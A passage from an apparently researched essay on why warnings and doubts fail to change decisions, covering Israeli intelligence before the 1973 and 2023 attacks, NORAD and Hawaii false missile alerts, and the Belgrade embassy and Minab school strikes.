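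Finally, the government gave analysts of their own to other organisations, including the Mossad (foreign intelligence), the Shin Bet (internal security), the Foreign Ministry and the army's regional commands. CIE also lists a new intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Kuperwasser says attempts to establish this post never lasted, because the agencies resisted and prime ministers did not want a go-between. He adds that only military intelligence could still put together the whole picture.

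The arrangements did badly in an early test. Between 1973 and Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977, Egypt sent many signals that it wanted peace. Israeli military intelligence doubted Sadat's sincerity almost until his plane landed. This time it was too pessimistic, which suggests that an office for worst cases does not protect against every fixed idea. In 2023 Bar-Joseph wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had properly studied how well the remedies worked.

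### How far the warnings of 2023 got

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, broke through the border fence. Its fighters and others who followed them killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli intelligence had believed that Hamas was deterred. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025 and quoted by Bar-Joseph, describes an assessment that Hamas could be restrained and was neither interested in a wide war nor preparing for one.

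Israeli intelligence obtained one version of Hamas's attack plan, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", in 2018 and another in 2022. Hamas meant to defeat the Gaza Division, the army formation guarding the border, and seize towns in southern Israel. Similarly, in 1973 military intelligence knew the Arab war plans almost completely, as the Jewish Virtual Library notes. Before both attacks, analysts treated the plans as something the enemy might like to do.

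| Warning | Highest level it is known to have reached | Disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from military intelligence, March to July 2023, that Israel's internal divisions were weakening deterrence | Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister | How far his quarrel with the services affected their view of Hamas |
| The "Jericho Wall" plan | The head of the army's operations division, who wrote about it in July 2022; by one newspaper account, a General Staff discussion | What military intelligence made of it, and whether an instruction to prepare had any effect |
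| A Gaza Division officer's warning, about two months before the attack, that Hamas was training for the plan | The division's intelligence officer | Whether anyone else senior saw it |
| A similar warning in July 2023 from a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications | A colonel connected with the Gaza Division | Whether her own superiors took it further |
| Reports from soldiers watching the border | The Gaza Division | Whether its intelligence staff dismissed them or they got lost higher up |
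| Activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza on the last night | The Chief of Staff | What the officers who discussed it thought it meant |

The Gaza Division officer's case most resembles Siman-Tov's. His superior called the idea of a broad attack "pompous" and "not serious". About a month before the attack, the Chief of Staff, Herzi Halevi, visited the division, but the superior did not show him the warning. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that the woman in Unit 8200 had compared a Hamas exercise with the captured plan. The colonel praised her analysis but called the scenario imaginary. She objected in writing that it was a plan to start a war.

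The soldiers at the border, most of them young women, reported faster Hamas training, convoys of pickup trucks near the fence and Hamas men studying Israeli surveillance equipment. "It was clear to everyone that something was about to happen," one of them said afterwards. According to some testimony, the division's intelligence staff belittled their reports, but other witnesses said the division took them in and somebody above it lost them.

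Letters about deterrence did reach Netanyahu, and in July the head of the Shin Bet gave him what he called a strategic warning of war. These warnings were about how a bitter dispute over Israel's courts was affecting its enemies in general. Netanyahu thought they were exaggerated. Even if he had believed them, he would not have learned that Gaza was the place to reinforce, because the assessment of Hamas had not changed.

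### The last night

The Shin Bet had arranged for Hamas fighters to carry Israeli SIM cards, which would show up when the fighters switched them on for a ground attack. Tamir Hayman, who had directed military intelligence until 2021, called this signal a red button that "screams war" when it flashes. The signal appeared in the hours before the attack.

Halevi discussed the signs by telephone with the heads of Southern Command and the Operations Directorate. The director of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, was on holiday in Eilat. His staff told him of the signs, but he did not join the call. The head of the Shin Bet went to his headquarters and sent a small team south, a response suited to a raid by a few men. Nobody woke Netanyahu or his defence minister, Yoav Gallant, before the attack began at 6:29. Accounts differ on whether the messages that reached Netanyahu's office that night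 gave anyone there reason to wake him.

Waking them might not have helped, since they would have heard the same reassuring interpretation. The more important omission was that, according to Bar-Joseph, neither Halevi nor the head of Southern Command nor the division's commander issued any alert order.

In November 2025 a panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, judged several of the army's inquiries inadequate. The army then began re-examining how it had handled the captured plan, so the account of who knew about "Jericho Wall" may still change.

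### Assigned and sincere dissent

Israeli journalists have reported that the head of the review office challenged the assumption about Hamas in writing in the weeks before the attack. If so, his papers should have gone to all the major decision-makers, and none of them acted. Bar-Joseph names only the border observers and two non-commissioned officers in Unit 8200 as known to have departed from the consensus, and concludes that no analyst in the research division openly disagreed. He infers this from the lack of evidence of any disagreement there, and acknowledges that he has no concrete information about the division's discussions in 2023. But if the reports about the review office are right, a historian looking for dissent did not count an official dissenter who had put his objections in writing, which would suggest that such papers may not come across as dissent.

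Psychologists have compared sincere dissenters with people assigned to argue against a group. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups produced more and better solutions when they faced a sincere dissenter. An assigned advocate helped less, even when the group knew he held the view he was arguing. In a related experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, people who heard an assigned advocate tended to think up further arguments for what they already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, found that genuine disagreement made groups' search for information before a business decision more balanced, and that a devil's advocate had a weaker effect.

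Assigned dissent is still better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with expert advice alone. Unlike the advocates in those experiments, the Israeli office's officers are specialists with access to the intelligence, and they may well believe what they write. But the people in the experiments met their advocate only once, while generals read the office's papers for years.

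An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose war breaks out in one month out of a hundred. A review office argues that an attack is coming before every war, but also in nine quiet months out of ten, because that is its job. A general who knows this should raise his estimate from 1% to only 1.1% when the paper arrives. Suppose an ordinary analyst writes such a memo before one war in five, but in only one quiet month in a hundred. His memo should raise the estimate to about 17%, even though he misses most wars. The general is right to learn little from the mere existence of the office's paper, but he should still read it, because evidence such as missing radio traffic counts the same whoever points it out.

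### Why the doubts changed so little

A shared assumption explains most of the intelligence failure in 1973, when Israel had excellent information and Zeira misread it, but somewhat less of the one in 2023. The army's inquiry found that military intelligence had for years lacked important information about Hamas's strategy and its decision to attack. Bar-Joseph therefore calls 2023 fundamentally a failure to collect intelligence. The assumption contributed to that failure too. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to the simple radios Hamas used in training, although civilians who tuned in heard a lot.

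Having several agencies did not help, because they shared the assumption and much of the same evidence. They relied heavily on one secret source of intercepted communications. The Shin Bet's network of human sources in Gaza had been badly damaged in 2018, and military intelligence had stopped running agents there more than a decade before the war. The inquiry also criticised a research culture without enough doubt or argument, and the right to send a dissenting memo is of little use in such a culture.

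Officials may have ignored the review office because they were used to it. The experiments make this plausible, but nobody can confirm it without knowing what the office wrote and who read it.

The observers and the woman in Unit 8200 had no authority to put even one company on alert, but Halevi and the two commanders below him could have done so on the last night. They seem to have lacked a rule for acting on a warning that was serious but unproven. Israel had built an alarm for a ground attack but had not tied any automatic precaution to it.

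Dayan had been more willing to act without proof in 1973. On 24 September, when he heard that Syrian reinforcements threatened the villages on the Golan Heights, he said that losing even two or three would be an unprecedented catastrophe. He accepted the assessment that war was unlikely, but the army began to reinforce the Heights at once. By the time Syria attacked, 188 Israeli tanks were there instead of the usual 77. Before 2023, Israeli officers had thought Hamas could seize a village or two, and the army had moved some of its troops from the Gaza border to the West Bank.

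## Cancelling a false alarm: NORAD, Norway's rocket and Hawaii

When Israel's commanders received a serious but unproven warning in October 2023, they had no automatic precaution to take. The US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers, had one during the Cold War. If its screens showed incoming missiles, crews went to their aircraft and started the engines while officers worked out whether the warning was true. Missiles from the Soviet Union would take about thirty minutes to arrive, and those from submarines could take less, so the officers had to catch a false alarm within minutes.

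### How the United States checked a warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the warning system. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. Computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed the data. NORAD sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve centre in Maryland.

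This gave officers two independent checks. Something that resembles a rocket's heat in satellite data seldom also resembles a missile on radar. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data straight to all four command posts, so a duty officer at SAC could compare NORAD's account of a submarine attack with the sensor data.

When something looked threatening, the posts conferred by telephone in one of three ways:

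1. A *missile display conference* brought together the duty officers at the four posts.
2. A *threat assessment conference* added senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help forces survive an attack.
3. A *missile attack conference* added the President. Nobody had ever convened one.

Before an alarm went higher, NORAD's commander had to judge whether the data showed a threat and how reliable they were. His staff often handled such warnings. From January 1979 through June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four alarms went on to the next level, a threat assessment conference.

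A confident reading from one sensor was not enough to confirm a missile launch. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar reported this "with high confidence", according to Odom (1979) in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, but it had tracked part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The Pentagon had put William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, on the conference call. Odom told Brzezinski that the call was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records.

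### Exercise data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. NORAD was testing new software with a simulated attack, which it had planned to run on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force's *721st MSG*. The simulated data somehow entered the live system. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Before the incident, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get one for lack of funds.

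Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real mass attack would not have produced, according to a declassified account from the National Security Archive. Inconsistencies also began to appear at NORAD after about a minute. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers there checked the raw satellite data, contacted the radar sites and found no sign of an attack. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the alarm was dismissed after six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and the President's airborne command post for nuclear war had taken off without him.

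The alarm reached a threat assessment conference. Senator Hart later asked why neither Carter nor the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, had been told at the time. NORAD's officers answered that they had seen a very high probability of error almost from the start. Reports that America's leaders had not known also disturbed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who complained to Carter. But the officers had first checked the alarm against independent evidence, which gave them a better reason for their silence than Stanley Reinartz had when he did not tell his superior at NASA about the O-rings.

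### A faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual.

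The first false count, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The second began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, when SAC's screens showed two missiles from submarines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, records what followed:

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| Under 2 | The count has risen to 200, and SAC orders bomber crews to start their engines. |
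| 6 | SAC's screens show 2,020 missiles. |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screens begin to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed. |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 33 | SAC's alert ends. |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident by telling everybody at once that there was no threat. But the conference also triggered automatic precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne headquarters prepared to take off, did so after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours.

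NORAD then tried to find the fault by running the same equipment in the same configuration, with a new program that was supposed to catch the error. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June the fault returned and the program missed it. SAC's crews started their engines again. The duty officers convened a display conference within two minutes, and NORAD immediately declared "no confidence" in the displays. SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes, about half as long as the first, and the alarm never reached a threat assessment conference.

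One of these alarms may nearly have reached Carter by another route. Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later headed the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at about the right hour and produced a count of 2,020. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which were part of the November alarm, so he may have merged the two incidents. He was also repeating what Brzezinski had told him. If the story is roughly right, the alarm almost reached the President through a private telephone call while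 duty officers in the formal conference were already dismissing it.

The repairs addressed both the equipment and the rules:

- The test message now reported only the state of the line and had no space for a number of missiles.
- NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that went off if it sent a real warning.
- SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.
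- The posts kept voice lines open to one another.
- NORAD opened a separate site for testing in September 1980.

The GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in 1981 that the changes should prevent a repeat of the November and June errors. But Brown told Carter to expect another false alert one day from some unrelated fault. He also worried that officers accustomed to false alarms might ignore a real one.

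### How safe the checks were

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war. Brown likewise relied on "human safeguards". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic, because officers might have reacted more strongly in a political crisis or if the Soviets had happened to be testing missiles at the time.

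The second possibility was plausible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviets launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the unusual predicted path of one led to a threat assessment conference. If the false numbers had appeared that day, an officer who checked the satellites would have found real launches and would have had to notice that there were four, not 2,020. The sensor check worked well in 1979 and 1980 partly because the sensors showed nothing.

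A Soviet warning officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to make a similar judgement on 26 September 1983, when the satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably misled the satellites. Most of what is publicly known comes from recollections published after the Soviet Union collapsed, above all Petrov's own, rather than from records made that night. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and nobody can say what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. He probably stopped a dangerous error from going further, but the evidence falls well short of the common claim that he single-handedly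 prevented a nuclear war.

### Norway's notice to Russia

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia's government weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the crews of the early-warning radars, and exactly where it stopped is unclear. Norway had launched hundreds of smaller rockets from Andøya, so an official could easily have taken this notice for routine. This rocket was larger and flew much higher, and on radar it could resemble a missile from an American submarine.

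The radar crews reported the rocket, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. He said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal that connects the president to his commanders. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen, as the scientists had planned.

How close Russia came to retaliating is disputed. The incident is often described as the nearest any leader has come to ordering a nuclear launch, but that description rests heavily on Yeltsin's remark, and he had a political reason to look alert and in command while his war in Chechnya was going badly. Opening the briefcase is also some way short of deciding to launch. The radar crews did their job properly given what they knew. They needed to have the notice at their screens before the launch, with enough detail about the rocket's path to match it to what they were seeing. A faster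 alarm system would not have helped them.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency began preparing for North Korean missiles in 2017. During a drill on a Saturday morning in January 2018, the agency issued a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The warning, which included the words "This is not a drill," went to phones, televisions and radios across the state.

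*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert systems. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) reports the state's own investigation. The table follows Wiley except for the 8:18, 8:19 and 8:26 entries, which come from Oliveira. Oliveira's times for some of the other events differ from Wiley's by a few minutes.

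| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | A supervisor starts an unannounced drill during a change of shift. |
| 8:07 | A warning officer sends the live alert. |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds, and the staff learn that the alert is public. |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor, David Ige, that the alert is false. |
| 8:10 | The agency informs the US Pacific Command, which already knows there is no missile, and the Honolulu police. |
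| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission of the alert. |
| 8:13 | Staff start contacting counties and broadcasters. Calls from the public clog the agency's lines. |
| 8:18 | The agency's press officer gets in touch with staff and learns that the alert is false. |
| 8:19 | A news organisation, Hawaii News Now, tells users of its app that the alert was a mistake. |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat. |
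| 8:24 | Ige shares the agency's post. He says later that he did not know his Twitter password. |
| 8:26 | A staff member calls the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the gateway for alerts, and does not get through. |
| 8:27 | Staff discuss how to send a correction over the alert systems. |
| 8:30 | They reach FEMA. |
| 8:31 | A manager logs in and starts preparing the correction. |
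| 8:45 | The correction goes out over the alert systems. |

The drill used a recorded message that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but wrongly included "this is not a drill". The officer at the terminal said he had heard only the second phrase and believed the attack was real. The FCC could not interview him, and Wiley did not judge whether to believe him. The officer needed nobody else's approval to send the alert. The software listed live and test alerts in the same menu and showed the same prompt before sending either: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

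The cancellation at 8:12 stopped the alert from reaching phones that had not yet received it, such as those that were switched off. It did not remove the message from any screen or tell anyone that it was false. According to Oliveira, the officer sat without responding when he was told to cancel the alert, and a colleague took over his mouse.

### Where the 38 minutes went

The staff took one minute to discover the error. Nineteen more minutes passed before they met to discuss sending a correction over the alert systems. They spent four minutes choosing the type of message and speaking to FEMA, then fourteen preparing and sending the correction.

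The agency had no message ready to cancel the alert. Its missile alert checklist had twenty steps. The last few covered a missile that proved not to threaten Hawaii, but none covered an alert sent by mistake. The drill ended at step seven. Staff had run through the checklist successfully 26 times, so they were well practised at raising the alarm. Planners at the agency had already noticed that it needed an "all clear" message, but nobody had made one. Oliveira concluded that if they had made one in the previous two months, the delay would not have happened.

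Staff also believed, wrongly, that they had to consult FEMA before sending the correction. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) announced that day that it had acted "after getting authorization from FEMA". Oliveira lists this belief as a cause of the delay. The call itself took little time, because everyone agreed within 45 seconds on which type of message to use. But the belief may help explain the earlier nineteen minutes, since people who think they need permission are less likely to start writing a correction. The lack of a template explains the last fourteen minutes better, because staff had FEMA's agreement by then.

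Telling the governor at 8:09 did not speed up the official correction. Hara (2018) points out in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* that people mistakenly thought elected officials were mainly responsible for timely warnings, when state law gave that job to the agency's warning centre. The checklist also had no step for telling the press officer, which in Hara's view delayed informing the media and the public.

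Hawaii's fixes were mostly simple. The agency created a correction template and added an "all clear" option to the menu. It suspended missile drills and required that supervisors be told of any future ones. It also required two qualified officers to approve every alert and every test, and asked its software supplier to separate tests more clearly from live alerts.

McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators that the FCC would advise other authorities to plan for false alerts and to correct them over the same systems that had carried them. The FCC's rules had required states to have plans for sending emergency information, but not for preventing and correcting false alerts. The FCC later required broadcasters and other participants in the Emergency Alert System to notify it within 24 hours of learning that they had sent a false alert, as NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability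 of Emergency Alerts* explains. These reports may help the FCC find recurring faults, but they do not tell the public that an alert was false.

### Spotting the error and undoing it

Hawaii's staff spotted their error about as quickly as the American officers spotted theirs in 1979, but they took longer to cancel the alarm because the task was much harder. In 1979 and 1980 nobody had yet decided to retaliate, and the correction only had to reach a few trained officers over dedicated telephone lines. The officers making the correction already knew whom to call, unlike an officer in 1999 who had a last-minute doubt about a target in Belgrade. In Hawaii the alert had already gone out, so correcting it was closer to issuing a recall than to raising a doubt. The correction had to reach much of a population of 1.4 million, plus some 200,000 visitors.

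SAC's officers could also check the warning themselves. People in Hawaii could only wait, look online or telephone the agency, and it became harder to get through as more of them called.

NORAD was not always quick either. SAC's alert on 3 June 1980 lasted 33 minutes, only five minutes less than Hawaii took to send its correction. Officers had doubted the warning almost at once, but by then crews were in their aircraft and other commands were following their own checklists. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off after the danger was over because the rules tied its departure to the conference and did not cancel it when NORAD dismissed the threat. NORAD had prepared well for all five of the conditions that let a doubt change a decision, but its procedures for undoing precautions were weaker.

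A prepared cancellation sent by mistake during a real attack could bring people out of shelter, which may be worse than a false alarm. Hawaii's requirement for two officers should make that less likely, though it adds a short delay. On 13 January the delay would have been small, since several officers in the room already knew that the alert was false.

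## Belgrade 1999 and Minab 2026: corrections that never reached the target list

The officers who dismissed NORAD's false alarms could check each warning against satellites and radars that had no part in producing it. People reviewing a proposed air strike may have no such independent check, because the coordinates, the description of the building and the list of protected sites nearby can all depend on the same neglected databases.

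On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The crew hit the building they had been ordered to bomb. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry say the missiles were American and the target record was years out of date. Before each strike, somebody in the American government had noticed something wrong with the target record.

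### How a site becomes an approved target

John Hamre, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, explained the procedure to a House committee on 22 July 1999. Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, divided it into four stages:

1. In *target guidance*, the president and his advisers set the aims and limits of the war, and decide which actions a field commander may order himself.
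2. In *target development*, staffs in Washington or in the field nominate a site and compile a target folder on what it does and where it is.
3. In *target approval*, senior officers ask whether the site is legitimate, how its loss would affect the enemy, and whether a different hour or direction of attack would spare people nearby.
4. In *execution*, a crew carries out the order.

During development and approval, staffs also compare the coordinates with a no-strike list of embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship.

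The people who approve a target do not normally question its location. Hamre said that senior officers assume the staff who developed the target have located it properly. The decision-maker therefore judges whether to bomb a military headquarters, trusting that the coordinates belong to one.

### Looking for 2 Bulevar Umetnosti

The intended target in Belgrade was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav army. The CIA nominated it and assembled the whole folder, which it had never done before. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, testified beside Hamre. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) contains his account of what went wrong.

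The CIA had the directorate's correct street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but a bomber needs coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer consulted two commercial maps and one American government map, and none of them showed the directorate. He then used intersection and resection, which soldiers learn for locating a distant object, or themselves, by drawing lines through known points. Officials at the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999) said the known points were other buildings in the district whose addresses the CIA had. The method gives only an approximate location, and it led the officer to the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

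The later checks all missed the mistake:

- Three meetings at the CIA reviewed the nomination, but nobody described or questioned the method. The folder carried no caveat about the location, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate.
- Reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with coordinates that an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency had entered in a database. Tenet called this process circular.
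- They searched for protected buildings nearby. Every database still had the embassy at its old address, about four miles away, although it had moved in 1996.
- They looked at satellite pictures, which showed no flags or seals. An imagery analyst could confirm that the building had the same outline as on the map, but not who was in it.

So the folder had passed several checks, but only one person had worked out where the directorate was. This resembles the Tonkin file, in which one mistranslation supported several items of evidence. A reporter at the May briefing asked whether anybody had separately checked that the coordinates matched the address. An official replied that in retrospect someone should have, and that the discussion had been more about whether the target was appropriate and what else the bombs might damage.

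American diplomats had visited the embassy, and some CIA employees knew where it was, but nobody consulted them because nobody was looking for an embassy. A 1997 report gave the correct address, but no one copied it into a database because the report was about something else. When reporters asked in May whether anyone had told the database staff about the move, officials had already searched their messages and found nothing. The report had turned up by July. A targeting officer with no reason to search for it was unlikely to come across it, given how long it took investigators who knew what they were looking for.

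One reporter asked who had been responsible for reporting the embassy's move. "Anybody," an official answered, and listed diplomats, civilian intelligence officers and the military. Perhaps each group assumed another had reported it. Tenet said the databases existed to catalogue targets, so embassies got little attention. He also said that staff found maintaining the databases unrewarding, and that managers cut this work first when money was short.

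### Two telephone calls to Naples

One intelligence officer, whose job did not include targeting, suspected a mistake. He heard of the nomination by chance and remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away.

On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer responsible for the target at the task force headquarters in Naples. He said he thought the building was in the wrong place and that he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his suspicion, but he did not manage to pass it on before he left for training on 6 and 7 May. Tenet blamed this on "a variety of circumstances" without explaining them. The officer did not yet know that the directorate was on the target list.

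He returned to his office on the afternoon of Friday 7 May and learned that the bombing was due that night. He could not reach the same man in Naples, but a second officer there told him the aircraft was on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters, but memories differ about what he said and what the others heard. People in Europe said they had understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate, even if it might not be the headquarters. The aircraft bombed it shortly afterwards.

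Nobody involved, including the man who doubted the address, thought the building was an embassy. His doubt could have meant that the bombs might hit a less important building of the directorate's, or that the building belonged to somebody else and they might kill people who had nothing to do with the war. Listeners who had already accepted the folder would naturally have assumed the first. If he had been able to say "embassy", one sentence would presumably have been enough, since everyone knew that embassies were off limits.

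Timing is one of the five conditions that let a doubt change a decision, and the second call nearly failed it. Tenet said that senior managers might still have been able to intervene, but nobody told them. On 4 May, with three days left, the officer was already speaking to the right headquarters about the right target, but his inquiry was unfinished. The man in Naples might reasonably have expected to hear from him again if it turned out to matter, and then heard nothing for three days. Tenet's testimony does not mention anyone in Naples marking the folder as disputed or asking for a delay until the question was answered, so the doubt seems to have depended on one man being at his desk.

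American newspapers reported in April 2000 that the CIA had dismissed one officer over the bombing and reprimanded six others, and that Tenet had commended the officer who raised the doubt. The commendation was sensible, but it did not establish whom an officer should call with doubts about a future target.

Tenet insisted that no one had knowingly targeted the embassy, but China's government rejected that explanation. Hamre found no sign of intentional wrongdoing and claimed that, of more than 900 targets struck in the campaign, the embassy was the only one that staff had misidentified during target development. His 99.9 percent success rate was provisional, because investigators had not yet established whether human error or mechanical failure had caused 14 of the 30 cases of unintended damage he described.

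### The school at Minab

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the future school building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated the building from the rest of the compound, and the school had its own entrance. Builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Surveillance in December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard, according to IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*. The American military still listed the site as a Guard facility.

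The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. Officials who took part in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from many small failures. They asked for anonymity and said they could not share everything. CNN's sources were also anonymous, so the final report may contradict some of the claims that follow.

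The number of dead is also uncertain. According to Straight Arrow News, Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, or 182 people, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. The investigative outlet Drop Site News matched Amnesty's figures and counted 26 teachers among the dead, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. A letter from senators, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), cites reports of at least 175 dead and about 120 children. The counts from outside Iran's government agree closely on the number of children, and state media's figure is much higher.

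### The analyst's note of 2019

Bloomberg reported that an intelligence analyst had detected changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. CNN also reported that an analyst had noted the changes in a separate tool and that the note never reached the commanders. (Aydogan (2026), summarising the CNN report for a Turkish news agency, attributes the observation to a surveillance tool and does not mention an analyst.)

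If these reports are right, the analyst had written down contrary evidence about exactly the right site at least six years before the strike. Like the fabrication notice on the Iraqi exile, the note was not attached to the claim it contradicted. The Iraqi notice was at least sent to readers, but there is no report that anyone sent the analyst's note to the people who maintained the target record.

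The analyst may have had no reason to follow up. In 2019 nobody was about to bomb Minab, so there was no general to warn and no mission to stop. The officer who doubted the Belgrade address ran out of time, but the analyst made the observation years before the decision to strike. An observation made that early has to be stored where the eventual decision-maker's staff will look, since its author may have changed jobs or forgotten about it by then.

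### Warnings that the records were old

CNN reported a second claim on 7 July 2026, that senior commanders had set aside warnings about old data. The warnings were in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), an older Pentagon database of targets, and its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). Both indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Three sources said commanders approved some of the strikes anyway, and two of them attributed this to "expediency". One said of the intelligence behind the school strike, "It was obviously old info."

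The warnings seem to have been about the age of many records. CNN's sources did not say that anybody told a commander there was a school at Minab. A warning that applies to much of a list is easy to disregard. Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 of 1,000 records carry an age warning, and that three of the 600 describe buildings whose use has since changed. A commander who approves any one of the 600 has a 99.5 percent chance of being right, but one who approves them all will bomb three wrong buildings.

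In this example, heeding the warnings would have meant checking 600 sites rather than giving up the strikes. If an analyst needs half an hour to examine a recent picture of each site, the check takes 300 hours, or ten hours for thirty analysts. A real check might take longer, and the Pentagon's analysts had thousands of sites to update. But the school's painted walls and separate entrance were visible even in commercial pictures.

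The analysts had to choose which records to update first. According to IBTimes UK, they began with mobile missile sites and aircraft, which could threaten American forces, and put fixed sites in a lower category. There is a good argument for that order, because a missile launcher, unlike a building, can move overnight. But a building's use can change, and a database with the correct coordinates may then be badly wrong about what stands there. Tenet had described the same priority in 1999, explaining that military targets came before embassies in the databases because they endangered American troops.

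The rush was partly avoidable, because staff could have checked Minab at any time after 2017. Bloomberg's sources said that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. But Senator Tim Kaine refers in a letter to "preselected lists of targets" (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026), and the information on the Guard facility had not been thoroughly reviewed for years. The Turkish outlet Harici reports that the move from MIDB to MARS was years behind schedule.

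### What Maven's users expected

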